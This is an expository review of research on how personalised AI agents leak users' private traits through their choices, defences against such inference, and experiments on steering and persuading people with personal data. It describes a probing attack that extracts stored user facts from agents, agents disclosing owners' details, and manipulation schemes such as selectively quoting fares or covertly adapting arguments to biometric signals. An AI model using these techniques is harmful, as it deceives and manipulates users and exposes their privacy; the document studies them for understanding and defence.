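Bayes' rule shows how much the choice should change the outsider's mind:

odds after the choice = odds before × P(choice | vegetarian) / P(choice | not vegetarian)

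Suppose 1 user in 20 is vegetarian, so the odds are 1 to 19, and the agent recommends vegetarian restaurants to 90% of vegetarians and 15% of other users. Such a recommendation is then six times as likely if the user is vegetarian. Seeing one raises the odds to 6 to 19, a probability of 24%, so the user is still probably not vegetarian.

Repeating the restaurant request adds little, because an agent that chose a vegetarian restaurant for being good and nearby would probably choose it again. The outsider learns more by asking the agent to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet, because the restaurant's location no longer matters. If a vegetarian menu is also six times as likely for a vegetarian user, and nothing else connects the two choices, the odds that the user is vegetarian rise to 36 to 19, or about 65%. If the agent orders meat instead, the user is much less likely to be vegetarian.

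Li and colleagues' method, UMPeek, follows the same logic without calculating probabilities. It forms possible explanations for the agent's choices where a request left them open, then selects further ordinary tasks that could tell these explanations apart. It keeps only the explanations that the agent's behaviour supports and does not contradict.

The formula also shows why this problem is hard to avoid. If the agent made the same choices for vegetarians and everyone else, the two probabilities would be equal and the outsider would learn nothing. But the agent would also fail a vegetarian who expected it to remember their diet. Personalisation is only useful if it changes the agent's behaviour, and anyone who sees the changed behaviour can learn about the user from it.

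Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) add in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* that harmless pieces of behaviour can be revealing when combined. A calendar entry, an earlier conversation and a few later recommendations might together show that someone is having medical treatment. They therefore argue for testing an assistant over many interactions instead of checking one answer at a time.

However, outsiders can learn only from behaviour that reaches them. If the assistant sorts restaurants for Hanna on her own screen, nobody else sees the sorted list. The restaurant she chooses receives one booking, and a caterer receives one menu.

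### How much the outsider recovered

Li and colleagues tested their method on about 49,000 cases, using four existing sets of personalised tasks and three systems for storing an agent's memories. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 would mean the outsider recovered every relevant fact and added nothing false. UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100.

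That lead reflects the earlier methods' poor fit for the test as much as the new method's strength. None of the earlier methods was designed to interpret an agent's choices, and most try to make a system reveal stored text or hidden instructions, which the test did not allow. The two best, which tied, infer traits from written text, and one of them is the method Staab and colleagues used on Reddit comments.

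A fairer comparison used the same approach with a fixed list of follow-up requests. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, the fixed list scored 0.281 and the full method 0.651, although both made about 15 follow-up requests. The agent's first reply alone scored 0.003. Most of the information came from choosing each follow-up request based on earlier answers, as in the catering example.

Recovering a fact did not always make the agent's next actions predictable. The researchers used the recovered facts to predict the agent's behaviour in three other tasks for each case. On a scale from 0 to 1, these predictions scored 0.289, compared with 0.147 for the best earlier method. On the multiple-choice tasks they scored below 0.09, even though the method had recovered many of the users' preferences there. These predictions concern the agent that serves the user, so they don't show that an outsider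 could predict Hanna's own behaviour, let alone change it.

### Tests on commercial memory services

The researchers also tried three commercial services that store memories for agents: Google's Memory Bank, Amazon's AgentCore Memory and Mem0. They gave each service invented conversation histories and let it decide what to keep. They then chose 20 facts per service that it had definitely kept and allowed the outsider three requests for each. Each case had one fact to find, so UMPeek's average score of 0.500 means it found about 30 of the 60. The best earlier method scored 0.180. UMPeek's lead was clear on Amazon's service and Mem0, but on Google's the margins of error overlapped.

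One request to Mem0 was for lesser-known places to visit in Iceland. The answer favoured places good for taking pictures, and from this the method correctly inferred that the user liked travel photography.

Researchers checked 206 facts that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had been told, and found that it had kept only 28. They tested 25 of those 28, and in every case the agent's first reply revealed the preference through a choice that matched the fact.

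In all these tests the researchers sent the requests to accounts they controlled. A real outsider could do the same only if the agent answers people other than its user. If an assistant talks only to Hanna, a stranger can't ask it about restaurants and then catering, though a business might still learn something from a series of her orders.

### Defences and what they cost

Li and colleagues tested three defences. PrivacyChecker examines whether a reply shares information that is inappropriate in its context. The second, based on theory of mind, considers how the person asking might use the reply. The third, Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control, compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without the user's data, and withholds choices once the difference has revealed too much.

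The table shows how much the outsider still recovered after up to 16 follow-up requests, and how well the agent did its job on each set of tasks. Recovery is the average F1 score across the four sets. Usefulness is scored differently for each set, so those scores are comparable only within a column.

| Defence | Recovery by the outsider | Usefulness: multiple choice | Usefulness: everyday tasks | Usefulness: tool use | Usefulness: long conversations |
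|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual control | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With PrivacyChecker, the outsider could still recover about 65% of what they could recover without a defence, compared with about 90% under the theory-of-mind defence. Both defences check one reply at a time, so they can miss what several replies reveal together. A vegetarian restaurant and a vegetarian menu each look harmless alone, but together they suggest that the user is vegetarian.

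Counterfactual control gave the strongest protection, leaving the outsider with a little under 40%. It also made the agent less useful than the theory-of-mind defence did on all four sets of tasks. Relaxing it made the agent more useful on all four, but let the outsider recover more on three. No setting tested both stopped recovery and kept the agent as useful as it was without a defence. This follows because the defence measures how much the user's data changes the agent's choices, and the outsider learns from the same changes that the user wants.

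PrivacyChecker impaired tool use and long conversations more than counterfactual control did, while protecting users less on average. A poorly chosen defence can therefore make an assistant less useful without providing the best available privacy.

Another approach is to let the agent personalise its choices but hide them from outsiders. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tried this against websites that infer what a user wants from the pages an agent opens. Their defence downloads all the pages linked from a site, whatever the user's interests, and the agent reads the ones it needs from the local copies. This cut the website's F1 score for recovering the subjects of users' questions from 0.89 to 0.39. Recall hardly changed, but precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29 because the website inferred many false interests alongside the real ones.

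The defence required more than four times as many page downloads, but only 10–30% more text for the language model to process. It is better at hiding what an assistant reads than what it orders. Hanna's assistant could download every menu in Graz to hide which one she wanted, but it would still have to send the caterer her order.

### Agents that resemble their owners

An outsider may also learn something from an agent that nobody is questioning. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, so many had probably worked for their owners before posting. Most agents that had posted were publicly linked to their owners' Twitter accounts, so the researchers could compare 10,659 agents with their owners.

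Researchers measured 43 features of the writing of AI agents and their owners, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood and style. On 37 of these, owners with higher scores tended to have agents with higher scores. For example, people who wrote more about cryptocurrency tended to have agents that did too.

The resemblance was weak, with correlations for those 37 features ranging from 0.02 to 0.17 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Even the strongest, for the use of capital letters, accounts for only about 3% of the variation between agents. The researchers had at most ten tweets per owner, which probably made the correlations look smaller than they are. They cite earlier work in which the same person's style on two platforms correlated at only 0.10 to 0.15. Still, an outsider who saw only an agent's style would learn very little about its owner.

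The resemblance seems to be specific to each owner. On all 37 features, agents resembled their own owners more closely than they resembled randomly chosen owners. Shared interests do not explain most of this. When agents were swapped only among pairs that wrote about the same topics, the real pairs were still more alike than the swapped ones on 28 of the 30 features that did not measure topics. Some supposed agents may have been people posting by hand, but 32 of the 37 relationships remained after the 2,142 most suspicious accounts were removed.

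The cause of the resemblance is less clear. An owner might describe the desired personality in a settings file, or the agent might pick up habits from months of conversation and from files on the owner's computer. Luo and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because agents without a public description resembled their owners about as much as agents with one. But they could not see the private settings or the conversations. Their data also cover only the network's first week and so do not show agents growing more like their owners over time.

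In some cases, the agents could also have influenced their owners. The paper rules this out on the grounds that the tweets came before the agents' posts, but the researchers collected each owner's latest tweets on 7 February, after the agents had started posting. An owner who tweeted about their agent's recent posts would appear more similar to the agent.

Agents revealed more about their owners through plain disclosures than through style. A language model searched the agents' posts for personal information about owners that was not in the agents' public descriptions, and found some with high confidence for 34.6% of agents. Of the posts it flagged, three quarters mentioned the owner's work, 27% a location and 2.4% health. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. The researchers checked a sample of the findings by hand and rejected 12%. They could not tell whether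 the remaining statements were true, since agents can invent details, or whether an owner had approved them.

Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to disclose something. An increase of one standard deviation in resemblance was associated with a rise of 1.3 percentage points in the chance of at least one disclosure. This is small next to the average chance of 34.6%, so an agent that writes nothing like its owner may still tell strangers where that person works.

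## Steering people by their movements and past choices: three experiments

The studies of location records, forum posts and tool calls mostly stopped at identifying a person or guessing a trait. In three older experiments, researchers tried to change what people did. One experiment chose coupons for shoppers based on their paths through a mall. Another arranged the rewards in a computer game based on each player's earlier choices. The third sent phone prompts encouraging people to walk, timed at random so that researchers could measure each prompt's effect. None involved an AI assistant, but an assistant such as Muse, which keeps notes on the nudges its user responds to, could use similar methods.

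### Coupons chosen from shoppers' movements

*Mobile Targeting Using Customer Trajectory Patterns* (Ghose, Li and Liu, 2019) describes a randomised experiment in a large Asian shopping mall with 252 shops. The experiment ran for 14 days in June 2014 and produced 83,370 customer responses. The mall's free WiFi located each connected phone to within about two metres. To use the WiFi, customers had to state their age, gender, income range and type of bank card.

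The system compared customers' movements in four ways: when they came and left, where they walked, which shops they visited and for how long, and how fast they moved. Two people standing together in an empty corridor counted as more alike than two people in a packed concourse, because almost everyone passes through the concourse. The system then averaged the four similarity scores for each pair of customers:

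S = ¼ × (S_time + S_place + S_shops + S_speed)

An algorithm sorted the customers into ten groups with similar movements. If Hanna had been there, her phone would have received a coupon for her group's most popular shop among those she hadn't yet visited. The system therefore only had to find a shop that might interest her, which is easier than predicting her next step.

The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive no coupon, a coupon for a random shop, one based on their current location, or one based on their movements. The movement-based system might have done well simply by picking popular shops, so the researchers also resampled the other two coupon groups to give all three the same mix of coupons. The differences remained:

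| Basis for the coupon | Customers who redeemed it | Average spending in the advertised shop | Average spending in the whole mall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupon | – | – | $84.98 |
| Random shop | 14% | $22.21 | $82.26 |
| Current location | 21% | $40.03 | $170.12 |
| Movement pattern | 31% | $56.78 | $193.06 |

Coupons for random shops did not raise total spending. Coupons based on current location doubled it, and using the whole movement pattern added another $23. Most of the increase therefore required only the shopper's current location, although the movement pattern made a larger difference to redemption.

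Doubling someone's spending with one coupon would be a remarkably large effect. Customers recorded their purchases on forms at the shops, backed by a survey as they left, and the researchers dropped those whose forms were inconsistent. If the coupons affected who completed the forms properly, the dollar amounts could be misleading. The three coupon groups kept the same order when the researchers looked only at the 25 shops with the highest sales, but in that analysis customers with random coupons spent more in the mall than those with no coupon ($96.57 against $84.98).

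The researchers found no detectable difference in how well movement-based coupons worked for first-time and returning visitors, so the system did not need a long record of each customer. It did need other people's records, and the mall had a year of data on its customers' movements and purchases. Most of the ten groups did not differ detectably in age, income or gender, so the movements probably revealed something that the WiFi form did not.

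Customers who were walking more slowly than their own average when a coupon arrived were less likely to redeem it, perhaps because they were already absorbed in a shop. The drop was smaller for movement-based coupons than for random ones. Movement-based coupons lost some of their advantage at weekends. *Digitizing Offline Shopping Behavior*, an earlier version of the study, suggested that close targeting may narrow shoppers' attention and reduce impulse buying.

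Using location for marketing is now routine. Goic, Guajardo and Ma (2026) cite surveys in which 8 in 10 marketers use location data.

### Rewards arranged to steer a choice

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a system that learned to steer people by controlling when they received rewards. Players chose 100 times between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the system decided which squares would pay. It was trained to make players choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not make the target pay more often than the other.

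The researchers first trained a model to imitate human players, using the choices of 484 people who had played without any steering. The model was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of earlier choices and rewards. In each round t, it gave a probability π_t to each square. Training reduced the total error

L = −Σ log π_t(a_t)

where a_t is the square the player actually chose, and the sum covers all players and rounds. With natural logarithms, a choice to which the model had given a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the error, while one to which it had given 20% adds 1.61. The model therefore improved by giving higher probabilities to what people really did.

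The researchers then trained a second network, the adversary, to play against this imitation. The adversary learned by trial and error, earning a point whenever the simulated player chose the target. Training took at least 100,000 steps, far too many to run with volunteers. When real people played, the first model followed their choices and passed its summary to the adversary, which set the next rewards.

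The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares carry the same number of rewards. Simulated players chose it 76.4% of the time.

In simulations, the adversary usually began by placing rewards on the target until the player favoured it. It then placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw them. One simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. The adversary placed a reward on the other square right after each such attempt, when the player had gone back to the target.

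Much of this success depended on knowing how people in general respond to rewards. When the researchers trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of the model of human players, it achieved only 58.1% on the human model. Adapting to each player's choices may also have helped, but the researchers did not give human players a fixed schedule of rewards for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 20 points came from adapting.

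Another of their experiments used no information about the individual. Players had to press a key whenever a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary could only choose which 10% of the 350 rounds showed the rare shape. It had learned from 770 earlier players, who were more likely to make mistakes late in the task, and it put more of the rare shapes towards the end. The new players made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came at random.

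In a third game, people decided how much money to entrust to the adversary. The sum was tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, became stingier, and returned nothing in the last round. The researchers also trained a version to make the two players' earnings more equal, and it succeeded. The same method can therefore work for or against the person, depending on the goal its designers set.

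Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to test whether mathematical models steer choices better than psychological rules of thumb. Loewenstein, in *Towards Choice Engineering*, reports that the mathematical models worked best overall. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) reports that 3,521 people took part, again with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. One entry rewarded the target side in a regular pattern, with gradually longer gaps, and interrupted the pattern whenever the player chose the other side. Like the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, this entry needed no earlier record of the player, because it responded to choices made during the game.

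### Prompts to walk at random moments

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2022) explains the design of HeartSteps, a six-week trial of a phone app that encouraged 44 adults to walk more. Participants chose five times of day that suited them. At each time, the app randomly decided whether to send a prompt, with a 60% chance of doing so, and a wristband counted steps over the next 30 minutes. Comparing the step counts with and without a prompt shows how the prompt affected walking.

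Five decisions a day for 42 days gave up to 210 comparisons per person, or 9,240 in all. The app skipped moments when its sensors indicated the person was driving or already walking, and participants could silence it for up to eight hours. Half the prompts suggested a walk of a few minutes, and the other half suggested brief movements to interrupt sitting.

At the start of the trial, a prompt increased steps in the next half-hour by 66%, or 167 steps, but the effect shrank over the weeks. The average increase over the whole trial was 14%, or 35 steps on top of the usual 253, and was statistically uncertain (p = 0.06). Walking 35 steps takes perhaps 20 seconds. Suggestions to take a walk added more steps, 271 at first and 59 on average, while suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect.

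Qian and colleagues warn that people can get used to frequent notifications and stop noticing them, and that interruptions can irritate people into giving up on an app. They also note that someone who walks after a prompt may walk less later, so an extra 35 steps in half an hour may not add 35 steps to the day's total.

The app used each person's location, the weather, the time and the day of the week to word its prompts. Because every prompt was tailored, the trial compares a tailored prompt with none. It does not show whether a generic message would have worked as well.

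### Do the gains come from knowing the individual?

A much larger trial of walking prompts came closer to answering that question. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers for two months. One group received no messages. The other three got one message a day from the same collection, but the researchers used a different method to choose its theme and time for each group:

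- For the random group, they left both to chance.
- For the fixed group, they used a survey about what kept each person from exercising.
- For the adaptive group, an algorithm learned from people's steps after earlier messages.

The analysis covered 7,711 people who qualified and had enough step data. In the first month, the adaptive group increased its daily steps by 218 more than the random group and by 238 more than the fixed group. The survey-based messages did no better than random ones. Some relied on pavements or stairs that people did not always have nearby. Records of behaviour were therefore more useful here than a questionnaire, although the algorithm also used the survey answers.

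In the second month, the adaptive group's lead over the random group fell to 147 steps and was no longer statistically significant. Its lead over the group that received no messages was 210 steps and still significant, but more people had withdrawn from the no-message group. The trial's planned main test was whether the groups differed in the second month, and none of the four comparisons Lee and colleagues had chosen for that test was significant.

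Even the first month's lead doesn't prove that tailoring messages to individuals helped. The algorithm learned from everyone in its group and came to send more messages in the afternoon and more about people's ability to exercise. If such messages work better for almost everyone, it could have beaten random messages without any tailoring. Testing this would require another group in which everyone received the messages that worked best on average. The algorithm relied most on earlier step patterns, body weight, age and the previous day's steps, but this shows only what influenced its choices, not whether tailoring them helped.

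*NudgeRank* (2024) has the same limitation. It describes a system that sent 1.12 million personalised health messages over 12 weeks. In one group of participants, people who received the messages took 6.17% more steps a day than those who did not. In another group, the difference was 1.89%. People opened only 13.1% of the messages. Those who opened more also walked more, but this may be because keen walkers are more interested in messages about walking.

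Learning what works for one person can take years. In HeartSteps, the average effect, estimated from 44 people, was a little under twice its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. With one person's data, the standard error would be about √44, or 6.6, times as large, and so more than three times the effect. To match the trial's precision, Hanna would need roughly 44 times as many prompts, or about five years' worth, and her response would have to stay the same throughout. An assistant can learn faster if it starts from other people's responses or if the effect on her is unusually large.

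An algorithm may also appear to have learned about someone when the pattern arose by chance. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined a later HeartSteps trial in which an algorithm decided when to prompt 91 users. For one user, it predicted almost from the start that sending a prompt would always be better than not sending one. For another, it predicted that prompts would work best at times of day when that user's activity was most regular. Since the algorithm chose partly at random and then learned from the results, a few chance successes could have produced either pattern.

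To check this, the researchers proposed running the same algorithm many times on simulated users who do not have the supposed pattern. If it often finds the pattern anyway, the original finding may be due to chance. A note that Hanna responds best to short nudges after 10 p.m. would need a similar test before anyone could trust it.

The systems differed widely in how much they knew about each person:

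| System | Information about the individual | Information from other people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mall coupons | path through the mall and details from a form | a year of customers' movements and purchases | 31% redeemed, against 21% with location alone |
| Reward game | up to 100 choices during the game | choices of 484 earlier players | target chosen 70% of the time, against an expected 50% |
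| Key-pressing game | none | responses of 770 earlier players | 11.7 mistakes, against 9.5 |
| HeartSteps | chosen times, location, weather and recent activity | no learning during the trial | 35 more steps per half-hour than with no prompt |
| PEARL | survey answers, personal details and step history | responses of everyone in the adaptive group | 218 more steps a day than random messages in month one |

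The mall experiment offers the best evidence that matching messages to people helped, because the advantage remained when all the groups received the same mix of coupons. But even that matching relied on knowing what similar shoppers liked. None of these experiments showed that a detailed profile of one person, without data on many others, would be enough to change that person's behaviour.

### Could an assistant use the same methods?

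Customers in the mall experiment rated their satisfaction with the visit 4.3 on average after a coupon based on their movements, compared with 2.6 without a coupon. An assistant that sent Hanna such a coupon would be advertising to her, but not necessarily manipulating her, because the offer is open and the discount gives her a reason to buy. It would come closer to manipulation if it used her movements to find a moment when she was too tired to compare prices, which the experiment did not test.

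The walking trials are also weak evidence about manipulation, because the participants had joined studies of physical activity and the prompts had an obvious purpose. Someone who wants to walk more may welcome a reminder to do so but ignore a prompt that serves someone else's interests. Because the effects faded, an assistant probably could not rely on repeating similar messages, although it could write new ones more easily than these systems did.

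The reward game is closer to manipulation, since the adversary hid half the rewards by exploiting players' habits. But players had no reason to prefer the left square to the right one, and only a cent was at stake in each round. The adversary also controlled everything players could learn about the squares. Hanna, by contrast, has her own reasons for choosing a train and can look up the fares herself.

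If she stopped checking, an assistant could use a similar trick to make her favour one railway. It could mention that railway's discounts when she was about to book and its rival's only when she had no plans to travel. Every fare it quoted would be correct, but she would gradually come to think the rival was expensive. None of these experiments tested such a scheme on real purchases.

Later experiments applied the two-stage idea to advice from AI systems. Researchers modelled how people combine a system's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter the explanations. The altered versions pushed people towards the decisions the researchers had chosen, and people often noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

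## Does personal data make AI more persuasive? The randomised experiments

Besides picking a coupon or timing a reminder, a chatbot can argue a case, answer objections as they come up and fit each reply to what it knows about the person. To talk Hanna into a later train, it could mention her Thursday appointment as well as the fare. Researchers have run randomised experiments to test whether such tailoring makes AI more persuasive. In some, personal data helped considerably, but in the largest it added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

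### Results in favour of personal data

Tailored persuasion is older than language models. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites evidence from 57 studies that printed health materials were better at changing people's behaviour when they matched the reader's background, habits and attitudes.

Language models made this kind of tailoring cheap. In 2024 Matz and colleagues published four studies comparing messages that ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile, such as personality traits or political ideology, with AI-written messages that ignored the profile. The messages included marketing, political appeals and health advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers found the tailored messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more after reading them.

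A year later, Salvi and colleagues published a study of 900 people that compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in short online debates. GPT-4 had basic demographic information about its opponents. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% and that its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such data. These figures seem to describe the same result, since a probability of 0.644 means odds of 0.644/0.356, or 1.81, which is 81% higher than the odds of 1 in an even contest.

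*Successive Training Stages* treats this as proof that personalisation is decisive. But GPT-4 had both its own skill at arguing and the personal data as advantages over the humans in that comparison, and the 81.2% does not show how much each contributed.

### A gain of less than half a point

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared language models that had personal data with ones that did not. They report 76,977 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of people at more than 42,000. The figures probably differ because many people took part more than once.

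British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a given position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

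They tried three ways of using personal data:

- They put the person's initial rating, and the person's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion, and gave it all of the same information. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction.

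Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes did more:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for models that the companies had already trained heavily, such as GPT-4o | 0.63 |
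| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for open models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.50 |

The last row compares two versions that differed only in their post-training, the training a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text. The paper's largest relative gains were 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting. The 27% is the increase from 8.34 points with a basic instruction to be persuasive to 10.60 with the instruction to use facts. Relative to the same 8.34 points, the gain from personal data would be about 5%.

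The models given no personal data in advance could still learn about people during the conversation. Someone arguing about rent control may soon mention that they are a tenant, and any of these models could use that. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of knowing some facts beforehand, which may be smaller than the total effect of adapting to the person.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from personalisation in political persuasion. They compared a generic message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive versions. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) recounts that in one interactive version, the chatbot asked reflective questions to help people persuade themselves of a new view. People moved roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing argument whichever version they received.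 Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, describe the gains from personalisation over a well-written generic message as modest.

The facts and claims were the same in every group, so tailoring could only change how they were presented. This isolates the effect of presentation, but it excludes an obvious use of personal data, which is to pick the facts that matter most to a particular person. Hanna might not care how an argument about rail subsidies is worded, yet care a good deal that it concerns her own train line.

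### Weak comparisons and different outcomes

The studies disagree partly because researchers compared personalised AI with different things. An AI system that is more persuasive than a person may be so even without personal data, as with GPT-4 in the debates.

Meguellati and colleagues asked 400 people to compare adverts written by a language model and by humans, both aimed at people with a particular personality trait. Participants preferred the model's adverts 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second experiment with 800 people, the model wrote adverts around general techniques, such as citing an authority or pointing out that many people had bought the product, and participants preferred its adverts 59.1% of the time. The two results are hard to compare because the second set of adverts also used pictures. Neither experiment tested the model's tailored adverts against its own untailored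 ones, so they don't show whether tailoring made the adverts more persuasive.

A weak opponent is a less plausible explanation for the results of Matz and colleagues, because AI wrote both sets of messages. The choice of outcome may explain part of these results. A reader can find a message persuasive because it suits them and still not change their opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

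But personalisation also helped on some measures closer to behaviour. Caffier and colleagues found that personalised posts raised more money than generic ones in one of their two donation experiments. They think the posts in that experiment suited their readers better because their writers and readers were more alike. Posts with false personalisation did worst throughout. An inaccurate user model of Hanna could therefore make an assistant less persuasive to her than one with no information about her.

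### Personality, values and circumstances

The two results may also differ because the studies used different types of personal data. Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles, while Hackenburg and colleagues used opinions and demographic facts. In their study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that differences in how researchers define and carry out personalisation may explain some of the conflict. If personality mattered most, an assistant that had learned Hanna's temperament from months of messages could be more persuasive than one that knew only her age and job.

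Rahman and colleagues tested the two kinds of tailoring separately, in an experiment on investment advice. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. None of the six possible rankings was objectively right. The companies were anonymous but the market data were real, and participants saw an argument for and against each company. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI system and ranked the companies again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had set in advance, whatever the participant had chosen.

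For half the participants, the AI matched its way of speaking to their personality. It also framed its arguments to suit the demographic details and values of half the participants, chosen independently of the first half. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same.

Framing the arguments to suit the person raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% (42 of 120) to 59.2% (71 of 120). It also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect on their choices.

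In Rahman and colleagues' study, demographics and values made the difference, which counts against the idea that personality data explain the stronger results. This evidence is not conclusive, because the study used personality only to adjust how the AI spoke, while Matz and colleagues sometimes matched the content to personality as well.

Tailored arguments may also have worked better here because the task was different. People often have settled views on politics, which are hard to change in a nine-minute chat. Few people have a settled view on three unnamed drug companies that look about equally good, so a little persuasion can determine how they rank them. Many of the choices people hand to an assistant are like this. Hanna may have firm opinions about taxes but not about which of two similar hotels in Vienna to book.

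Participants who got tailored arguments said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. A company that tracked only user satisfaction would have missed the effect on users' decisions. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence. Real assistants can now draw on much more than a short profile. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has let users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories".

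### How large an experiment has to be

Small experiments can produce both failures and exaggerated successes when the true effect is modest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much people differ. Suppose opinions vary with a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for what people thought beforehand. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 144 people per group. Detecting 0.43 points takes about 19,500.

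An experiment with a few hundred people would usually fail to detect a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If it did find a significant difference, the estimate would be many times too large, because a smaller one would not be significant. Some of the stronger results could therefore be due to chance. This is less likely for the investment study's difference of 24 percentage points, since chance alone would rarely produce half of that, but the study was a single experiment with one task.

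### Facts may matter more than profiles

Hackenburg and colleagues found that information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation, influenced persuasion more than personal information did. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to moral values and a focus on facts. The strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more people. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. On that estimate, having information about the person in advance added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

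One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to persuade with information and fewer than 10 when told to use other strategies. Appeals tailored to moral values were less persuasive than those made under a plain instruction to be persuasive.

However, strategies differ in more than their number of claims, so the link does not prove that adding facts increases persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a more direct test in which a chatbot talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. When the researchers told it to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief still dropped by 13.8 points on average, slightly more than with the longer version.

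If each claim added 0.30 points, making 8.5 fewer claims should have weakened the effect by about 2.6 points, but the uncertainty range in *Just the Facts* allows for a loss of at most 1.5. Political opinions and conspiracy beliefs may respond differently, but beyond some point the choice of facts probably matters more than their number. The effect also did not weaken detectably when the chatbot was no longer told to persuade but could still give facts and counterarguments.

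Personal data could help a chatbot choose those facts. People can believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons, and a rebuttal works only if it addresses the believer's own reason. But people usually volunteer their reasons in conversation, so the chatbot has less need for data collected beforehand. This may be why adapting to a person's replies can work well while a profile adds little.

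The methods that made models more persuasive in the political experiments also made their claims less accurate. A chatbot that persuades people with false claims manipulates them through deception, even if it knows nothing about them.

In Herweg's *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The share choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less. The experiment did not vary what the chatbot knew about participants.

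### Arguments adapted to heart rate and pupils

A profile stays the same throughout a conversation, but a watch or headset can measure changes in a person's body from one reply to the next. Wei and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could use such signals to argue more effectively. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, lasting six to eight minutes each. The model argued against opinions the participants had chosen on subjects such as education and the cost of living.

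In two of the conversations, the model received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the most recent turn. It was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor the instructions. Participants did not know about the sensing until the researchers told them before the last two conversations.

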